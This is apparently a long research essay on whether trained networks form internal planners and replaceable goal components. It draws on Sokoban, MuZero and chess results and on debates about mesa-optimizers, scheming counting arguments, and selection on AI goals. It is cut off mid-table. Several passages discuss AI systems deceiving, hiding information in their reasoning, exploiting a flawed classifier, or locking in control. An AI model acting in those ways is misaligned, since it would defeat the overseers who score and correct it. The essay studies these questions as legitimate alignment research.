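Large language models are evidence against the premise that training does not reward flexibility. They learn from text by people with very different aims, and developers then train them to follow instructions. The same weights can produce a sonnet, a proof or a bug fix, depending on what the user requests. One reader of Millidge's argument objected on these grounds that such models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals a human might have. The reader thought this was truest before reinforcement learning on outcomes, but expected some of the flexibility to remain afterward.

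The objection refutes the premise, since a model trained on thousands of kinds of request does earn reward for being able to switch between them. But it doesn't show that the model contains a goal component. An instruction is an input, like the marker that tells a goal-conditioned policy which end of the corridor holds the reward. The network might copy the instruction into a single internal representation that it uses for all its planning, or the instruction might activate one of many habits that the network learned separately. Both mechanisms would produce the same behavior on familiar requests, so researchers would have to intervene on the network's activations to tell them apart.

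The goal a user requests also differs from the goal that matters in arguments about scheming, which is whatever leads the model to carry out the request, refuse it or only appear to comply. A model could switch easily between requested tasks even if its reasons for doing them were spread throughout its weights.

### Sokoban with and without a planner

The premise about performance is the easiest to test, and Sokoban is a good test because a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network, later known as DRC, built from standard convolutional and memory layers. It had no world model or search procedure, yet it exceeded the best previous results on Sokoban.

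Chung and colleagues later compared DRC with several other designs, including Thinker, their agent that takes imaginary steps in a learned world model. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained simpler end-to-end networks on the same game. Unlike their feedforward networks, their recurrent networks carry an internal state from one move to the next.

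| System, after 50 million steps | World model or search when acting? | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network (Anokhin and colleagues) | No | 98.7% |
| Thinker | Yes | 94.5% |
| DRC, original result | No | 93% |
| Best feedforward network (Anokhin and colleagues) | No | 93.0% |
| MuZero (Chung and colleagues) | Yes | At most 45% |

A network with no planner got the best result. It makes one pass through four layers per move, while Thinker runs its world model many times. The recurrent network's advantage depended on carrying computation forward from one move to the next. Without that, a one-layer network solved fewer than 5% of levels, and the best feedforward network needed 16 layers. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a DRC network represents a plan internally, so a network can have a plan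 without a designated planner.

MuZero can improve on its low score when it is tuned for Sokoban. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) reached 97% this way in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Planning can also speed up learning. Chung and colleagues found that, after 20 million frames, Thinker solved 88% of levels and DRC solved 80%. When they trained Thinker's learning algorithm on 57 Atari games, its median score was 261% of the human level with the world model and 102% without it.

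The table shows that a network can reach the top of this benchmark without a planner, which supports Belrose and Pope's argument for tasks with a fixed goal and plenty of practice. It cannot show how much the planner itself affects performance, because the systems also differ in their networks and tuning.

### What search adds to MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues isolated the effect of search more clearly by turning it on and off in the same system. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, a small version of Go, Atari games and control of simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

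A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and chose actions without search, had a median score of 46.7%. Using full search in training, both to compute better targets and to choose the moves the agent learned from, raised the median to 90.3%, even though the agent still acted from its policy alone when tested. Using search during testing as well added the remaining 9.7 points. Search during testing was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, but helped only slightly in most of the other tasks.

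Most of the benefit of search therefore ended up in the policy, as we would expect from Millidge's account of amortisation. After training, an agent with a fixed goal can often do without the search. But the policy learned from the search, which used the reward predictor, so this experiment doesn't support removing the designated objective from training.

In a second experiment, Hamrick and colleagues tested whether MuZero's parts are interchangeable by replacing the tree search in trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action, including those the policy gives a low probability. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator of the environment instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying each of the five available actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. The researchers think the value function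 is unreliable for moves the policy would rarely make, because the agent seldom saw their consequences in training, and that tree search works better because it avoids those moves.

An experiment with MuZero provides some of the best evidence for the view that joint training makes components depend on one another. MuZero's designers gave the planner, the value function and the policy separate roles, but training fitted them to one another so closely that a different planner could not use the same value function. If this happens where engineers have drawn boundaries between components, it is hard to see why training should produce clean boundaries by default where they haven't. However, the experiment replaced the planner and not the goal, so it is only indirect evidence about goal components.

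Planning also did little to help the agents cope with new environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with an exact simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes. An accurate world model was of limited use when the planner's value function and policy had been learned on the original mazes.

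### Chess with and without search

Chess engines give a different result. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero. The first version played the move its policy network rated highest. The second looked one move ahead and chose the position its value network rated highest. The third used both networks in a tree search with 400 simulations. The table gives their Elo ratings. The larger the gap between two ratings, the larger the share of points the higher-rated player is expected to score.

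| Engine | Policy only | Value only | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Adding search to Leela's policy raised its rating by 566 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, the version with search would score about 96% against the version without it. Both versions had the same networks, so the gain came from how the engine used them when choosing a move.

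Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, with 270 million weights, to imitate the judgements of Stockfish 16, an engine that searches. They labelled about 15 billion moves with Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. Their network reached grandmaster level against human players without search, but its tournament rating of 2299 was 412 points below that of the Stockfish version that had labelled its data. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and a simple rule picks the highest, so it is not a pure end-to-end policy. Leela's policy network is a better example. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer version that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone.

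The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so they are not comparable with the tournament figures above.

Stockfish is also a counterexample to the generalisation about modules. Its programmers wrote the search procedure by hand. They trained its evaluation network separately, on value estimates from an earlier version of Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics, as Ruoss and colleagues describe. This assembly of separately made parts is rated above Leela, whose networks learned through self-play that used the search. The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC also combines a separately trained encoder and world model, and it did better than an end-to-end network at grasping and placing objects.

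Belrose and Pope's generalisation therefore holds for only some tasks. Separation lowers performance when the goal is fixed, practice is plentiful and the agent has little time to choose, because the policy can then learn most of what a planner would work out. It improves performance when the agent has time to calculate before it acts and small errors are decisive, as in chess and Go. It is also useful when the goal changes after training, because the developers can supply a new cost function or goal photograph without retraining the rest. The Sokoban and chess comparisons do not measure this last advantage, since every system in them pursued the same goal throughout.

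### Whether joint training rules out modules

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied to Belrose and Pope that even if networks trained as a whole always performed better, they might still contain modules. Evolution trained each organism as a whole, Wentworth pointed out, since selection acts on whether the animal survives and reproduces. Organisms still ended up very modular, with distinct organs such as the heart and the liver.

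The argument has a gap, because the comparisons between planners and end-to-end networks are about structure that engineers impose before training. They show that a network can do well without such structure, but they don't show what structure it develops during training. A DRC network and a simple table of habits would both count as end-to-end, although only the DRC network could contain a plan.

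Belrose answered that modularity is too vague a concept to settle the matter. Belrose had looked into it for alignment and interpretability research and found no usable definition, but was open to hearing one. Wentworth agreed that nobody yet has a good formal definition of modularity or search, but thought this shows only that the field is young, since every science began by studying things it could not yet define precisely.

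Belrose's answer works well against sweeping claims that trained networks are modular, but less well against the claim about goals. Researchers can test for a goal component by changing it, and the system passes if it pursues the new goal as competently as the old one. A system that becomes confused or gets worse at everything fails. This test gives the two sides something to measure, though they could still disagree about borderline cases, such as a system that pursues the new goal with half its former skill.

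The comparison with organisms is also weaker for goals than for organs. A heart does much the same job whatever the animal is trying to achieve, which makes it easy to separate from everything else. Motivation might be harder to separate. If humans fall somewhere between clean and messy, as Carlsmith suspects, then evolution produced modular bodies without producing a fully separate place for goals. Wentworth's example shows that joint training can lead to modules, but it doesn't show that a goal is likely to be one of them.

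The two sides also disagree less about current systems than the exchange suggests. Wentworth thought that Belrose and Pope's overall conclusion about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans. Wentworth also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search is a compact solution for current network designs, and expected most of the danger to come from different designs in the future.

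### Selection against simple, fixed goals

In 2026 a related debate began over what happens to goals after training, when capable systems compete and modify themselves. It started from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts that an intelligent agent with a fixed goal such as making paperclips is possible, but argues that competition would work against it. As an agent learns more, it replaces its concepts with better ones. A paperclip is a human-scale concept, so the agent would have to keep translating it into each new account of the physical world. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more capable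 but alter its goal. Rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open would not have these burdens. The post predicts that selection will favour those rivals, but does not assume they would be kind to humans.

The post grants the obvious objection that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources now to make more paperclips later. It responds that using a strategy temporarily is different from having motives that remain stable through every change in the agent's understanding. It offers human history as weak evidence, arguing that evolved drives such as curiosity and the desire for status have grown into particle physics and space flight.

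Critics objected that the thesis is about which minds a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. They agreed that competition makes some goals more likely than others, but said the thesis had never denied this. Some added that a standard reason to expect alignment to be hard is already that it is difficult to keep a goal intact as an agent's concepts change. The author answered that this difficulty should then apply to harmful goals too. Another critic observed that physics students learn quantum mechanics, which overturns their picture of matter, without changing their taste in art. The author thought a much larger increase in intelligence would have a different effect.

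A commenter on the post disputed that selection favours intelligence at all, arguing that ants are extremely successful because they fit their particular surroundings. If software agents can copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors, large numbers of simple, varied agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants are not competing for control of the world, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

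This argument partly conflicts with Millidge's. Millidge holds that specialising in one goal takes few resources, so training on a narrow task should produce a system bound to that goal. The post holds that being bound to a narrow goal is a large disadvantage in an open-ended contest. Both could be true, since training on a fixed task and competition in a changing world reward different things. But neither the post nor its critics measured the disadvantage of keeping a goal fixed, and it could be tiny for an agent able to do everything else the scenario requires.

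The debate is also about how simple and lasting a goal is, which is separate from where a system stores it. A simple goal can be spread through a whole network, as in the corridor policy, and a separate component can hold a complicated one. Storage does matter for the translation problem, because a goal component that refers to the world model's concepts can lose its meaning when those concepts change. In MuZero, real rewards keep correcting the reward predictor as the hidden states change. An agent that rewrote its own world model without such an outside signal would have to update the goal component on its own.

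The post's author considers lock-in the crux. An agent with a simple goal might gain control before competition could erode that goal, then prevent rivals from arising. The author responds that keeping control forever would require constant learning and self-repair, so the pressure on the goal would continue. But although the agent would still have problems to solve, it would have no competitors for selection to choose between.

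## The case that training will build one

A network that faces many different problems might do better by learning to work out good actions than by storing the right action for every case. Hubinger and colleagues used this idea to predict when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches for outputs that score well on an objective of its own. They expected this to be more likely if the tasks vary widely, training favours compact solutions, and the network can do a lot of computation before it acts.

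### Varied tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. This narrowing can happen during training, when gradient descent tunes the weights, or afterwards, when the network searches for an action.

Suppose training supplies P bits and the environment contains N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search when it acts uses up f(x) of the training bits. Gradient descent has to spread the rest over all N situations, but the network can spend its whole search on the situation in front of it. Each situation therefore gets

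(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. To see what happens as N grows, let P be 10,000 and, purely for illustration, let f(x) be x².

| Situations (N) | Bits per situation without search | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

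With ten situations, search hardly matters. With 1,000, it does all the work.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumptions favour search. It assumes that gradient descent has to split its effort N ways, which isn't true if a habit learned in one situation works in others. It also assumes that the effort needed to build a search doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that a search algorithm is much the same in every situation. But a planner needs a world model too, and a more varied world may require a larger one.

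Evolution illustrates why varied environments may favor agents that plan. Natural selection had to fit organisms to a great many environments, so it could give plants only simple policies. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they sense. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a search would add nothing because a few rules give perfect play.

### Compact solutions

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that search could emerge even if the training task never varies. In their example, a network has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn gets longer as the maze does, while a general path-finding procedure stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze after training on only one.

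A network has to be large and flexible enough to represent a search algorithm, but one with room to store every answer is under less pressure to find a general method. The training data may matter too, because a network that predicts what people write has to predict the results of their planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse whatever machinery it develops for this to do its own planning.

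John Wentworth developed the compression argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). Wentworth uses *general-purpose search* to mean a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries will look for a free hour first and then choose a shop near where they will be, rather than list complete plans and throw out the bad ones. This is *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer to guide the full search. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which corridors to try first.

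Shortcuts like these usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person will start with their calendar whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. This weakens Millidge's claim that a system able to switch goals must give up the shortcuts that make specialised systems efficient, since many good shortcuts would still work after the switch.

Search is also recursive. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one to Sacramento, and it can use the same routine for both searches if that routine accepts any destination. So a search with a replaceable goal could be useful even to a system that only ever has one final goal.

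This is a good answer to the premise that a separate goal component helps only when the final goal varies, but it doesn't establish that training will build a goal component in the full sense. The part of the network that briefly stores "get to Sacramento" need not also store the final goal of the trip. That goal could be spread over many habits that select destinations for the search. An experimenter who changed the stored destination would then redirect the network for one leg of the journey, after which the habits would supply the next destination as before.

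### Why training might prefer short solutions

Wentworth argues that a compact solution fixes fewer weights, leaving more free to vary. If each weight can take 256 values, each additional weight a solution fixes divides its share of all possible settings by 256. Gradient descent starts from a random setting, so it should be more likely to reach a solution that occupies a large share.

Wentworth believes this also rescues a version of the counting argument for scheming. This version counts the weight settings that implement each solution, rather than counting goals. If a search with a slot for a goal is the most compact way to do well, more settings should implement it than any other solution.

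There is good evidence that networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that classify strings of bits. They could accurately predict which functions training would find from how well each function fits the data and how often the architecture produces it before training. Simple functions are produced more often. But a function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a network that searches can compute the same function as one that has memorised the answers. We therefore can't infer from a bias toward simple functions which of the two training will produce.

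### Counting weights for K tasks

With lookup tables, the planner became smaller than separate policies at the fifth goal. In a neural network, the number depends on the size of each part. Suppose a network must learn K tasks in one environment, and storing a policy for each takes a million weights. A planner needs 20 million weights for a world model, 5 million for a search routine and 1,000 to describe each goal. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others. The stored policies take 1,000,000K weights and the planner takes 25,000,000 + 1,000K, so the planner is smaller from the 26th task onward. In general, the two are equal when

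K = (M + S) / (p − g)

where M is the size of the world model, S the size of the search routine, p the size of one policy and g the size of one goal description.

The result changes a great deal under more realistic assumptions. Policies for related tasks can share most of their weights, for example 10 million for recognising objects, with only 100,000 more for each task. A network without loops also can't run the same search routine repeatedly, so if a search takes ten steps, each depending on the one before, the network needs ten copies of the world model and search routine, or 250 million weights.

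| Tasks needed before the planner is smaller | Planner can reuse its weights | Planner needs ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 26 | 251 |
| Policies that share features | 152 | 2,425 |

The planner eventually wins in all four cases, but the number of tasks required varies almost a hundredfold. Nobody knows these sizes for a real network, or even how to count its tasks.

Small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, have shown a similar switch in experiments. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of tasks. In the simplest setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network predicted the next draw from the previous ones. It could memorise the urns and work out which one it was facing, or it could count the balls of each type drawn so far,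 which works for any urn. The networks behaved as if they had memorised the urns when there were few, and as if they were counting when there were many.

Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity:

log odds of memorising = γT^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

Here T is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α, and a third that sets the weight given to complexity, come from fitting the model to the trained networks. Across three kinds of task, the model's predictions correlated at 0.98 or higher with how close the networks' behaviour was to memorising.

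The formula also implies that the general method can be temporary. The accuracy term grows with training while the complexity term stays fixed, so at moderate diversity the networks first learned the general method and later switched to memorising. Wider networks memorised more. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical diversity, a network never makes this switch.

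The switch may happen because memorising becomes too slow, rather than because the network runs out of room. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), a small transformer had to label an item, either by memorising the label or by copying it from a matching example in its input. The network changed from memorising to copying at around 10,000 items. Nguyen and Reddy concluded that this happened because memorising takes longer as the number of items grows, so the copying mechanism forms first. Their theory allows for capacity to be the limit in other architectures, but here varied data was enough to favour the general method even though the network had room to memorise.

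*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents trained on the most varied tasks started on a new set of tasks at the level they had reached on the previous set. But over a long sequence of task sets, the same agents learned the least.

These results support one part of Wentworth's argument, that training on enough tasks favours one shared method over many stored answers. But the shared methods in the transformer experiments were counting and copying, which don't involve a search or include anywhere to specify a goal.

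### Short programs and fast programs

The planner in the K-task example saves weights by doing more computation. Each of its ten search steps uses all 25 million weights, so a decision takes 250 million operations if each use of a weight counts as one. A policy with shared features needs about 10 million operations per decision, however many tasks the network has learned. A penalty on description length would therefore favour the planner once there are at least 152 tasks, while a penalty on computation time would always favour the policy. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expected the first penalty to encourage mesa-optimizers and the second to discourage them.

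Ivan Vendrov objected in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that gradient descent does not favour search the way human programmers do. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search. For instance, a program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order needs very little code but is hopelessly slow. Gradient descent instead optimises the result of a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps, and any steps spent on searching are unavailable for running a better policy. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce a diffuse collection of heuristics, except in domains such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

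Vendrov also doubted that gradient descent selects for short descriptions. A common training penalty keeps the weights small, which is different from keeping the description short. Vendrov argued that if most weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution which leaves half its directions free already occupies a very large region. Those directions also need not line up with individual weights, so engineers might be unable to remove them by deleting weights.

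Because of Wentworth's points about problem relaxation, Vendrov came to see learned search as substantially more likely, but still rejected the compactness argument for current networks.

A limit on computation doesn't always rule out search. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers the smallest circuit that can perform a task. A circuit without loops uses each gate once, so keeping it small limits computation as well as length. If the task is to classify images using whatever training examples come with them, a table of answers grows with every new problem, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. With enough problems, the smallest circuit would contain the learning algorithm. A commenter objected that the fastest program would identify the problem and run a ready-made policy for it. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped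 function, where it seems hard to do better than stepping downhill. The commenter accepted that a table would fail on an infinite set of problems, but still expected good heuristics to outperform search.

*Proof idea* (2025) sketches an argument that idealised learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to weighing all programs within certain bounds on length, running time and memory. If that is right, an internal search has to be short enough to be favoured and fast enough to fit within the time bound.

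Limited computation could also affect which goal a learned search pursues. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans care directly about things like food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. People don't need to do that calculation because they evolved to care about useful proxies. Gradient descent might also produce a learned objective made up of proxies. That objective could be a long list, which would take more space to store than the short goal descriptions in the K-task example.

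### What counts as search

Belrose thought the compression argument was confused. In an exchange about *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose asked for a much more rigorous definition of search and for a reason to think that search is compact in the sense that matters for neural networks. Belrose thought that training either works against search or favours only harmless kinds of it.

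Wentworth already doubted that search is compact in current architectures, and also conceded that nobody understands search or the biases of neural networks well enough to make the argument formal. For now, Wentworth defines general-purpose search by behaviour, counting a system as performing it if the system can take in problems from a broad class and solve them. The inference from this behaviour to an explicit search inside the system again relies on recursion, because solving a large new problem means breaking it into smaller ones and solving those in turn.

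The behavioural definition of search is broad. Oliver Sourbut noted that it seems to include the standard matrix calculation for fitting a line to data, which computes the answer directly without comparing candidates. Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates several candidates and returns the best. Some of the disagreement about what training will produce is therefore about what "search" means. *Searching for Search*, a post from within the research programme, says that "we don’t even know what “search” is".

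Researchers can test for a replaceable goal without first agreeing on what search is, because a network could have either one without the other. A network could compare thousands of moves using a score that depends on every one of its layers, which would be a search with no separate goal. It could also accept a goal in one place and calculate the best action directly, with no search in Vendrov's sense.

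### Fixed depth, loops and long reasoning

Beren Millidge's Conjecture post distinguishing direct from amortised optimisation argued that the main constraint on mesa-optimizers is architecture. Search takes repeated steps and branches, but a standard language model processes its input in a forward pass, which runs through a fixed number of layers and cannot go back. Millidge thought this would make powerful search inside one pass quite difficult, although small versions may exist. For instance, language models can learn to fit a line to examples in their input, and might do so by running a few steps of an iterative algorithm.

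Recurrence removes much of this difficulty. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step and carries its intermediate results forward, so it can repeat a search step without storing another copy. In the K-task example, this moves the planner from the right-hand column (2,425 tasks) to the left-hand column (152 tasks). Vendrov agreed that recursion is a reason to expect training to favour search in recurrent networks, but not in the transformers then in use. The DRC network that plays Sokoban, one of the best-known candidates for a mesa-optimizer, is recurrent.

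A language model that reasons in writing has a loop as well. It produces one token, a word or part of a word, per forward pass and reads its earlier tokens on every later pass, so writing a thousand tokens of reasoning applies the same weights a thousand times. Millidge raised the possibility that a mesa-optimizer could form across many passes, perhaps by hiding information in the text, and noted that the purpose of a scratch-pad is to carry information forward. Wentworth agreed that language models can carry out a general-purpose search by imitating people who think out loud, but judged in 2024 that this didn't work very well. That judgement is now out of date, because developers have since trained models to reason at length.

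Long reasoning makes search more plausible, but the goal may then be in the written reasoning rather than the weights. If the model writes "the user wants the tests to pass" and plans from that sentence, an experimenter can change the goal by editing the sentence, without changing the network. The tendencies that led the model to write that goal, act on it and stop when it did are still in the weights, and could be as scattered as its other tendencies. Developers who penalise long reasoning also bring back the pressure on computation time, which favours answers prepared in training.

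*Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning about reward. In each environment, an agent can think about how its work will be graded and aim for a high score, or it can use a skill specific to that environment. If thinking about reward gives an advantage at the start and carries over to new environments at least as well as the local skills do, it takes over once the number of environments passes a critical value, even if it was rare to begin with. *Physics of RL* warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that local skills are no help to an agent that thinks about reward. A commenter added that the model includes no penalty for learning either approach. The habit that spreads in the model is reasoning about one goal in many settings, which a network could acquire without a separate component to hold that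 goal.

### What engineers' choices show

Designers have built many planning systems with a separate objective, such as the cost function in model-predictive control, the reward predictor in MuZero, and the goal image in V-JEPA 2-AC. This is good evidence that a separate objective is useful for planning, but much weaker evidence that gradient descent would produce one.

Engineers have reason to give a planning agent a designated objective because they want to inspect the objective, correct it and reuse the rest of the system, and because, as Vendrov observed, they like short programs. These reasons don't apply to gradient descent, which doesn't favor networks that are easy to edit.

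Engineers can install a complete planner at once, whereas gradient descent makes small changes, almost all of which have to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. An algorithm may work very well, but training may not reach it if the half-built versions perform badly. They suspect that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit. But some of the parts are useful on their own. Predicting the result of a move helps a network avoid bad moves, a value estimate helps it choose between positions, and looking one step ahead can help even if it never learns to look two. Training may therefore be able to build search gradually, but the usefulness of the finished planner doesn't show that it can.

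Value iteration networks and Thinker come closer to testing this, because each had to learn part of a planner. But engineers built the rest, so these systems show only that training can complete a planner when the parts that are hard to learn are already there. Hubinger and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks learned optimisation algorithms, and infer that training might be able to produce those parts too.

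Building in a planner may make a learned one less likely. Hubinger and colleagues expect hard-coded search to reduce the benefit of search inside the network, because the system already has the optimisation it needs. For example, MuZero's network would gain little from planning internally because a tree search already runs on top of it, whereas a recurrent network playing the same game without a tree search would gain more.

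## How far a designated objective controls what a planner does

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that a system can search through plans, score each one against an explicit objective, and still not pursue that objective in any general way. Their argument applies as much to planners whose designers supplied the objective as to networks that learned one. People on both sides of the debate about learned goal components tend to assume instead that such a component, if it existed, would determine what the system does.

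### A planner that avoids lawsuits

Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that plans operations. A language model writes n plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the program returns the plan with the lowest estimate. This is best-of-n sampling, with the classifier as the designated objective.

Belrose and Pope argue that the program's behaviour depends both on which plans the language model tends to write and on how the classifier scores them, so describing its goal as minimising lawsuits is incomplete. They compare the score to a Bayesian update, which adjusts existing probabilities in light of evidence rather than replacing them.

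If N is very large, they expect the program to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. They don't expect it to find plans for hacking its own server or blackmailing the hospital's managers. The classifier learned from past cases which features distinguish safe plans from risky ones, and a plan full of cleaning and checking has more of the safe features than one that involves blackmail.

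The cleaning plan leaves the patient untreated, and it can be read in two ways. If a hospital that never operates really faces fewer lawsuits, the search has achieved its objective and the designers chose a bad one. If patients would sue over not being operated on, the classifier is wrong and the search has exploited its error. Belrose and Pope intend the second reading.

### How far N samples can shift the choice

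Suppose 90% of the plans the language model writes are ordinary, 9.9% are cautious plans with extra checks, and 0.1% are cleaning plans. The classifier rates every cleaning plan safer than every cautious plan, and every cautious plan safer than every ordinary one.

The program returns a cleaning plan whenever the sample of N plans contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. It returns an ordinary plan only if all N plans are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.9ᴺ. In the remaining cases it returns a cautious plan.

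| N | Ordinary | Cautious | Cleaning | Shift from the language model (nats) | Upper bound on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 4.56 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 6.91 | 8.21 |

The shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability across the types of plan, weighting each type by its new probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

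Many papers had stated that best-of-n sampling shifts the distribution by exactly log N − (N − 1)/N nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the sample rarely contains the same one twice, but it can be far too high when the best output is fairly common. In the hospital example, a program that always returns a cleaning plan has shifted by log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. Taking more samples can't increase that shift, but the value given by the formula keeps growing.

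The language model largely determines which type of plan is chosen when N, the number of samples, is much smaller than 1/p, where p is the probability that the model writes a given type of plan. For the cleaning plan, 1/p is 1,000, so the program needs 693 samples for an even chance of finding one. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a type of plan by at most N. If the language model writes a blackmail plan once in a billion attempts, a program with N = 1,000 returns one at most once in a million runs, even if the classifier gives it a perfect score.

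The score largely determines which plan is chosen once N is well above 1/p. By then, extra samples hardly improve the typical result. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of N samples beats a single fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises that limit only from 99% to 99.99%, but it raises the chance of a cleaning plan from under 10% to near certainty.

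The comparison with a Bayesian update is exact for a related method, in which the system maximises the expected score minus a penalty β for each nat of divergence from the language model. The best distribution is then

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is the probability that the language model writes plan y and r(y) is its score. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the language model as the prior and the score as the evidence. A plan that is a thousand times less probable than another needs a score advantage of β log 1,000, or about 6.9β, to become equally likely. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a large advantage in score is no help to a plan that isn't in the sample.

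### Whether the example is too simple

A planner that picks the best option from a single random sample is very crude, and Belrose and Pope expect readers to object that a real learned optimiser would be more like an agent. They reply that any mesa-optimizer must, by definition, somehow use an internal classifier's scores to select high-scoring computations. A more complicated selection method would add its own biases, which would move the system's behaviour even further from its inner objective.

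This reply omits a difference in what the system scores. The hospital classifier scores the text of a plan by how closely it resembles past plans. A planner with a world model predicts a plan's outcome and then scores that outcome. A plan to sabotage the classifier would look nothing like a safe operation plan, but a sufficiently good world model might predict that it leads to a high score. Belrose and Pope's reason for ruling out such plans is therefore much stronger for the hospital program than for a planner that models consequences.

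John Wentworth, who defended the possibility of learned goal components, largely agreed that an internal objective need not correspond to anything in the world. But Wentworth expected evolution or training to make it roughly match natural structures in the world.

### The same balance in a tree search

MuZero's tree search also combines a prior with a score. The prior is P, the probability that the policy gives each action, and the score is Q, the average return the search has found below that action. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how the search balances them. They showed that the shares of visits approximate the distribution y that maximises

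Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (m + N)

where N is now the number of simulations, m is the number of actions and c is the exploration constant. The first term rewards actions with high returns, and the second penalises divergence from the policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuitive description of y as the distribution for which the search's selection formula gives every action the same score.

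The penalty's weight, λ, falls roughly as 1/√N, so the score gains influence as the search gets longer. Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, but the search finds that B is better, with a Q of 0.6 to A's 0.5. With c = 1.25 and these Q values held fixed, the formula gives the following shares.

| Simulations | λ | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
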